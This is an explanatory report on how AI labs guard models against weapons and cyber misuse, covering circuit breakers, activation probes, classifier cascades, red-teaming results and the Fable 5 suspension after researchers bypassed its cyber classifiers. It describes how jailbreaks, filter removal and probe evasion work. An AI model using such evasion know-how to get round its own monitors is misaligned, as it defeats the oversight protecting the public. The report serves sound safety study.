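The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that, according to the newspaper, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Digital Trends later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had the High rating in 2026.

### Google's early warning

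Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Under the framework, the company regularly runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that signals when a model may be close to one of these levels. An alert is a reason to investigate and prepare, but does not mean that the model has reached the level.

Google reported such an alert in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, and its abilities differed enough from earlier models' to trigger a full safety review. The review found that the model might have reached the alert threshold for "CBRN Uplift Level 1", according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. That level covers significant help for people with few resources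 who want to develop weapons.

In just over ten weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model might be at or near a weapons-related capability threshold, though none confirmed that a model had crossed one. Anthropic could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as if it had crossed one, and Google reported a possible early warning.

Google disclosed much less than OpenAI about its safeguards. Its framework lists possible measures against misuse, including safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and fixing jailbreaks. Google could use a blocking classifier as part of its monitoring, but the framework does not require one. Google has not said when it first used a classifier to block answers about biological weapons, and it published no error rates in 2025 that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. It later described using activation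 probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

A Google spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety team included scientists who specialise in assessing biological weapons risks, and that it ran internal exercises to test its models. These preparations are useful, but they provide little information about what happens when a user asks Gemini a dangerous question.

### xAI's topic filters

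xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Its draft safety framework from earlier that year had listed classifiers on prompts and answers among the safeguards it might use, but nothing published with the model showed whether Grok 4 had them. Outsiders also had no published finding on how close the model was to a dangerous level of ability.

xAI published a model card in August. It described filters for topics related to biological and chemical weapons, in addition to the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The documents therefore establish that xAI had such filters within about six weeks of the release, but not that they were working on the first day.

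OpenAI's two-stage system uses the topic only to decide which content needs a closer look, so a student who asks how vaccines work should still get an answer. A filter that blocks on topic alone is simpler, but it has to use much narrower topics, or it will refuse a great deal of ordinary biology. Narrower topics leave more room for an attacker to ask about something just outside them.

Users also asked Grok, Claude and Gemini about making biological weapons, according to Antena 3's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. People familiar with the conversations could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbots' limits.

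### Meta and the limits of filters on open weights

Meta had published its first Llama Guard classifier in December 2023, and by 2025 the series had a category for weapons capable of causing mass casualties. In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 models together with Llama Guard 4, which can check images as well as text. Meta published the weights of both, so anyone could download them and run them on their own computers.

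ChatGPT users can't switch off OpenAI's monitor, because it runs on OpenAI's servers. Meta's Llama Guard is a separate program from the Llama model it protects, so a developer who runs both has to send each prompt and answer through the filter and then act on the result. But someone who wants dangerous answers can leave the filter out without any skill or a jailbreak.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it at least comes with the model. But Pearl points out that people already know how to modify a model so that it no longer refuses, and leaving out a separate filter is even easier.

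The developer also loses the other layers of defence, since it cannot see conversations or ban users. It cannot make people install an improved filter, or withdraw a model they have already downloaded, however dangerous the model turns out to be. A licence can forbid misuse but is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

Llama Guard is still useful to a bank or school that builds a chatbot on Llama and wants to block harmful answers, because users cannot turn it off. Meta can also run filters on its own chatbot. However, these filters do not prevent misuse by an operator who chooses not to run them.

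The most important decision about an open-weight model is whether to release it. Meta said in its February 2025 safety framework that if it judged a model to pose a high risk of enabling a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack, it would keep the model inside the company until it had reduced the risk. A developer making that decision has to consider what the model could do without its filters and refusals, because some users will remove them.

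Open weights also limit what classifiers on closed models can achieve. Pearl said that other developers can train cheaper models on the answers of frontier models, and suggested that uncensored models might match the abilities of the most worrying models of 2026 perhaps two years later. Antena 3's summary also mentions researchers' concern about cheap Chinese models whose safeguards users can remove. If uncensored models do gain these abilities, a classifier on a closed model would only delay access to dangerous help. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve screening of DNA orders and detection of outbreaks, which OpenAI called for in June 2025. Researchers are also working on models that resist having their refusals removed.

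The table lists the main releases by these four companies. "Undisclosed" means that the company had not made the information public with the release.

| Company | Release | Threshold finding | Safeguard against biological or chemical misuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Below High | Reasoning monitor that can block answers | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Treated as High, as a precaution | Biology classifier followed by a reasoning monitor | 17 July 2025 |
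| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Reasoning model treated as High, as a precaution | Additional safeguards for High models | 7 August 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | May have reached the early-warning alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Start date and error rates of any blocking classifier undisclosed | 1 August 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed at release; topic filters documented in August | 9 July 2025 |
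| Meta | Llama 4 | Undisclosed | Llama Guard 4, which anyone running the model can leave out | April 2025 |

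## 2023 to 2026: from circuit breakers to activation probes in production

The misuse classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in 2025 read text and take extra computing power to run. Another group of defences works on the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Circuit breakers, published in 2024, change how the model computes these numbers so that the model breaks down when it starts to write something harmful. Activation probes only read the numbers and leave the model unchanged. The two methods are closely related, but only probes are publicly known to be in use. By February 2026, Anthropic and Google had both said they used probes in their products.

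### Concepts as directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, and the next layer works from that list. Researchers treat the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, and call it the model's representation of the text at that point. They can measure whether two arrows point the same way, or how far one extends in a particular direction.

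In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for starting with patterns of activations across many neurons, rather than with individual neurons and connections, as many researchers who study the inside of models do. To find the pattern for honesty, for example, they showed a model many texts, asked how much honesty each contained, and recorded the activations. They then looked for the direction that best accounted for the differences between the recordings. A new text's honesty score is the position of its activations along that direction.

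"Representation Engineering" (2023) describes representation reading, which finds concepts in a model's activations, and representation control, which changes the activations to change what the model does. Using control to make a model more honest raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The paper also reports that models have a consistent internal concept of harmfulness. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, but if harmful content produces similar activations however someone asks for it, the defender may not have to anticipate every wording.

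### How circuit breakers work

In June 2024, several of the same researchers used representation control as a defence. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities available to anyone who gets past the refusal. They aimed instead to disrupt the process that produces the harmful answer.

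Circuit breaker training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful material, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model. For models with good refusal training, they removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers, because a harmful request would mostly produce the activations of a model about to refuse. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For one model, it also includes examples of proper refusals.

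During training, the researchers keep an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the original model's representation of a text *x*, and *r*(*x*) the representation in the model they are training. For a text *x*ₛ from the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss is

*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*r*₀(*x*ₛ), *r*(*x*ₛ)))

The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle between them is wider than that. Training lowers the loss, so it turns the new representation away from the original one until they are at right angles. The "max" stops training from turning it further. In two dimensions, training might turn the arrow (3, 4) into (4, −3), and the cosine between these is 0 because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

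For a text *x*ᵣ from the retain set, the retain loss is the distance between the two representations:

*L*ᵣ = ‖*r*₀(*x*ᵣ) − *r*(*x*ᵣ)‖

Lowering this loss keeps the model's handling of ordinary text close to the original. The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × *L*ₛ + α(*t*/2*T*) × *L*ᵣ

The constant α sets the overall strength. Llama 3 8B was trained with α = 10 for 150 steps. The weight on the rerouting loss starts at almost 10 and the weight on the retain loss starts near 0, and both end at 5. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting harmful content and gives increasing weight to preserving everything else as it proceeds. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

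When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations shift away from those needed to continue, and it produces nonsense or a refusal. This requires no separate classifier or extra computation while the model runs.

### Attack success and the cost in refusals

Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used to train the circuit breakers. The table also includes a version of Mistral that other researchers had adversarially trained. MT-Bench scores conversational ability out of 10, and the last column gives the share of 500 harmless requests that each model refused.

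| Model | Average attack success | Most successful attack | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral, adversarial training | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

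The models' scores fell by less than 1% on both MT-Bench and a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Adversarial training lowered Mistral's scores far more and protected it less. This was striking because making models more robust had nearly always made them less accurate.

The last column shows refusals of harmless requests. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused four percentage points more of these requests, which would be 40,000 extra refusals per million. Anthropic's first viable classifiers added 3,800 per million conversations. The comparison is rough because the requests came from different sources, and because Zou's team was trying to stop all kinds of harmful content, while those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Training the circuit breakers on a narrower set of harmful examples might have caused fewer refusals, but it would also have protected against fewer kinds of harm,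 since circuit breakers trained on one category worked best on that category.

Later evaluations found circuit breakers weaker than first reported. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against them, although with a kind of access that users of a hosted chatbot do not have.

### No confirmed use by a frontier company

Several of the people who invented circuit breakers worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company that combined the technique with related methods in its own version of Llama 3. But no frontier company has said publicly that it uses circuit breakers.

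xAI came closest. Its draft safety framework of February 2025 listed circuit breakers among the safeguards the company "may potentially utilize" (xAI, 2025). The August version named only safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on prompts and answers. The framework dated 30 June (xAI, 2026) lists the same three kinds of safeguard. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so one of them may have used circuit breakers without saying so, but there is no public evidence of it.

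Anthropic has given reasons for preferring a separate component over building robustness into the main model, for example through circuit breaking. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expected the built-in approach to have side effects on the model's performance, leave less freedom to patch the defence later, and complicate an already complex training process.

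The point about patching seems the strongest. A company can retrain a separate classifier without touching the main model, but changing a defence inside the main model means altering and retesting the product. A classifier's flag also gives the company a record it can act on. A circuit breaker leaves no such record unless the company adds a way to detect when it activates, for which Zou and colleagues suggested a probe.

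For developers who publish their weights, one advantage of circuit breakers over Llama Guard is that the defence is part of the weights, so an operator cannot simply leave it out.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

Researchers have used probes since 2016 to study what information neural networks hold at each layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score *z*, called a logit, which the probe converts into a probability:

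*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%.

A probe reuses activations that the main model already computes to write its answer, so it only has to do the final sum, while a text classifier has to process the whole conversation again with its own layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* illustrates the difference with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

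Zou and colleagues had already compared probes with circuit breakers in 2024, using the same training data. They set the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. On Mistral, the average attack success rate across five tests fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a slightly more complex probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. The probes achieved most of the benefit without changing the model. But the attackers in these tests did not know about the probes, and the researchers warned that attackers can generally get around probes easily, as they can text filters.

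In a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the main model. Using either method to screen traffic before it reached a very large classifier cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

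All of this relied on attacks that people had written against other systems. The team warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model that the attacker is manipulating. It also warned that in any screening arrangement, if an attacker can get the lightweight first check to score a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger classifier.

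### Anthropic's exchange classifier and cascade

Anthropic addressed part of this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. The work began when red-teamers attacked the first generation of classifiers again and found jailbreaks that exploited the way they judged prompts and answers separately. These jailbreaks made the model less capable, but by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this variation because it suggested that someone could find a jailbreak that reduced the model's capabilities less.

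They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. To compare the systems, they asked red-teamers to find one jailbreak that worked on eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

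Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one of the two against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. These counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and a system no better than the older design would have about a one in five chance of producing two or fewer.

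The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now read the answers. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a larger classifier. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so Anthropic can set it to flag exchanges very readily without annoying users.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which alone cut compute threefold.

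### The expected cost of one request

The expected cost of a cascade follows from two numbers, the cost of the first check and the share of requests it passes on. Suppose that the larger classifier costs 1 unit per request. If the first check costs *c*, and it passes on a share *f* of requests, the average cost per request is

*c* + *f* × 1

Anthropic's small classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for over three quarters of that, and the total would still be about 0.33 units if it passed nothing on.

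A probe removes most of this minimum. In Anthropic's final system, the probe used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute was about 0 + 0.055 = 0.055 units. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues reported.

| Design | First check on 1,000 requests | Larger classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier alone | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
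| Small classifier, passes on 10% | 333 | 100 | 433 |
| Probe, passes on 5.5% | about 0 | 55 | about 55 |

With a probe as the first stage, the compute used depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe flags. Anthropic could double that share, passing on 11% of traffic, and still use only about a quarter of the compute that the cascade with the small classifier needs.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

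A probe produces a score after every token, but each training exchange has only one label. This creates two problems, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to address each one.

The first is that a single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation. The team therefore used logit smoothing, which replaces each token's score with the average over the latest *M* tokens:

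z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*, where *m* = *M*

The averaging window was *M* = 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of about 20%. Without smoothing, the score of 8 alone would give a probability above 99.9%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

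The other problem arises when two conversations open with the same harmless words, but only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's estimate towards 50% for both. The probe should classify the opening as harmless, because nothing harmful has happened yet.

The researchers solved this with a softmax-weighted loss, which counts some tokens much more than others:

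*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of harm after token *t*, based on the smoothed score, and *y* is the label for the whole exchange. The penalty ℓ is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, as in the first generation. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1 and are largest where *p*ₜ is highest. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are on those tokens.

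For example, if an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three successive points, their weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. If the exchange is harmful, the total penalty is only 0.09, because the low first score has almost no weight. With equal weights the penalty would be 1.26, mostly from that first score, even though it was right when the probe gave it. If the exchange is harmless, the total penalty is 2.9, because the false alarm at the end gets almost all the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one confident alarm stops the answer.

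The team tested the resulting probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Each change alone improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped, and the attack success rate was then about 1.4%. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it would burden biologists and chemists more if a company used it alone.

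### The combined system

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Instead of leaving the decision to the classifier, the system then combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Combining a probe with a text classifier works because the two tend to make different mistakes. The scores of two text classifiers were more alike than those of a probe and a text classifier, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Together, the probe and the larger classifier stopped more of the old jailbreaks than either did alone.

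Anthropic used the system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares it with the other designs.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
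| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The combined system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to compute use if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic, whereas the company's published 2025 system added 23.7%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a company runs a new system on real traffic without changing what users see. Of every million requests, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, less than 1% of those escalated.

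Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the probes, since the company's newer version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. The cascade of two classifiers also refused slightly less than the combined system. The probe's main contribution was to greatly reduce the compute the system needed.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the combined system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues called the system the most robust they had tested. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but at the cascade's rate the same number of attempts would have produced only about 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. The test showed no obvious loss of robustness,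 even though the combined system uses an eighth of the cascade's compute.

It also doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak by someone more skilled or better equipped. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it after substantial effort, using automated tools.

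Researchers still disagree about whether probes are harder to deceive than text classifiers. Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer, but this contrasts with warnings from Zou's team and Anthropic's own 2025 study. The red-teaming does not resolve the disagreement, because participants attacked the probe and the classifier together. Deceiving a probe is also harder for an outside user than for a researcher, because a hosted service does not reveal its activations or the probe's score.

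### Google's problem with very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and even ordinary programming requests. The probes read only the user's prompts, and the team trained them on short ones.

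Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for whole collections of software. The simplest probe missed 99.1% of attacks in prompts of this length, compared with 13.7% in short prompts. It averaged its scores over all the tokens, so the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. If 100 tokens score 5 and the rest of a million score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with only harmless tokens.

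The team's first remedy, called MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of the average. In its simplest form, the change is

from *f* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n* to *f* = max(*z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ)

This reduced the share of missed attacks in long prompts to 0.4%, but it created false positives, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, 63% of harmless million-token prompts would contain at least one such score.

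The version the team selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. This prevents a single odd token from triggering it and keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged out over the rest of the text. Anthropic's smoothing works on the same principle.

The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team instructed to act as a classifier.

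| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False positives, short coding prompts | False positives, long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

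The selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An alternative, training a probe directly on long prompts, gave similar accuracy but made training 22 times more expensive because the activations for such prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

Google also automated part of the search for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probes and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax by itself. Its best design performed about as well as the team's.

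When deciding how strict to make the probes, the team weighted a false positive on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It gave much less weight to false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions, and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

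The probes were much weaker against people trying to evade them. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of jailbreaks generated by an automated red-teaming system, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The researchers acknowledged that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they reported no human red-teaming comparable to Anthropic's. The probes seem better suited to catching ordinary misuse in very large volumes of traffic than to stopping a determined expert.

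### What the companies have said about deployment

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had informed the "successful deployment" of probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and they thanked a Google team for adding the probes to the product. They did not say when the deployment began, what happens when a probe flags something, or how often the deployed probes are wrong.

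A detector's error rate on real traffic can differ greatly from its rate in a test. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied four kinds of detector that read the internal states of small open-weight models. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts written for research. At that threshold, a linear probe for Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the false-positive rate back down, but it also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of jailbreak.

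A company with millions of users has plenty of real traffic for setting a probe's threshold, while outside researchers have to rely on public datasets. Companies therefore have an advantage in building probes, and outsiders cannot judge a deployed probe from published tests alone.

Anthropic extended its use of probes to detecting cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using them to flag possible misuse as the model writes its answers, and was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Cyber Security News reported that there were six new probes for cybersecurity.

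## 2026: cyber-capable models, the Fable 5 suspension and gaps in coverage

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at breaking into software to release to the public. The model could find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and write exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws) with little human help. Anthropic's main safeguard was to limit access to a small group of partners who defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

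Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to everyone, relying on classifiers to make that safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions with the same weights. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's own rules did not require the new cyber classifiers. Its compliance framework, written to meet laws such as the EU's AI Act, has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to run a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run one alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added the classifiers anyway because the model had done so well on its tests. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities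 in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores up to 16 points on each. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then, averaged 5.56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44.

The classifiers use the combination of a probe and a larger classifier that Anthropic had tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their training data leaned towards long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

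Under a new approach, most of Anthropic's products send requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. This makes false positives less disruptive, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block far more. The Decoder reported that more than 95% of sessions at launch were unaffected by the classifiers, which could therefore have interrupted almost one session in 20. On Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the same design would have refused one request in 2,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session contains many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. These include attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

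### Which cyber requests Fable 5 answers

A weapons classifier can block most of its core subject, but a cyber classifier has to account for security professionals, who break into their clients' systems as part of their job. Anthropic later published the four categories that it trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
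| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
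| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic also monitors traffic offline, so it may later review a request that the classifiers allowed. These classifiers don't cover scams or cheating at video games, though separate ones cover some of this activity.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help people find flaws that other widely available models can find, because it thinks this helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. But a classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find, often before anyone knows it exists, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocked a wide range of requests that were probably harmless. It relaxed the rule within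 three months. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

Tests before the launch suggested that the classifiers were hard to bypass. In one, automated attackers had 400 turns to get help with offensive tasks and could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked them. SC Media reported that the attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on realistic ones. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, but no universal jailbreak.

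Anthropic also ran the classifiers on ExploitBench, where they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. None of the attempts were disguised, so the test measures how well the classifiers recognise open misuse. The flag came after 27 turns on average, by which time the model may already have done some useful work.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that the AI security firm 0DIN had tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and that 11 of them worked on the first day. That was a sharp drop from the 91 working jailbreaks 0DIN had counted on Opus 4.8 and the 130 on Opus 4.7. These counts don't measure how harmful the answers were, and 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early because the model became unavailable to everyone three days after launch.

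### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted senior US officials on Thursday 11 June, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. CyberScoop wrote that Amazon's report alarmed the Trump administration. On Friday 12 June, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

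The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Tom's Hardware reported that this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans and the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend software. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding at the time.

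Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next two weeks. The company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 came back first because Anthropic knew who was using it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

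The new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any later model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they could attack both before public release. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and set aside computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score and respond to jailbreaks. Until June, Anthropic had decided for itself when its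 classifiers were good enough for a release, but Fable 5 returned only after a government body had examined them.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not dispute that the technique worked, only how much the results helped an attacker.

Anthropic's main argument was that other models could have given the same help. It tried the same tasks on less capable models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart, and that the researchers had only got answers to probably harmless requests that were blocked as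 a safety margin.

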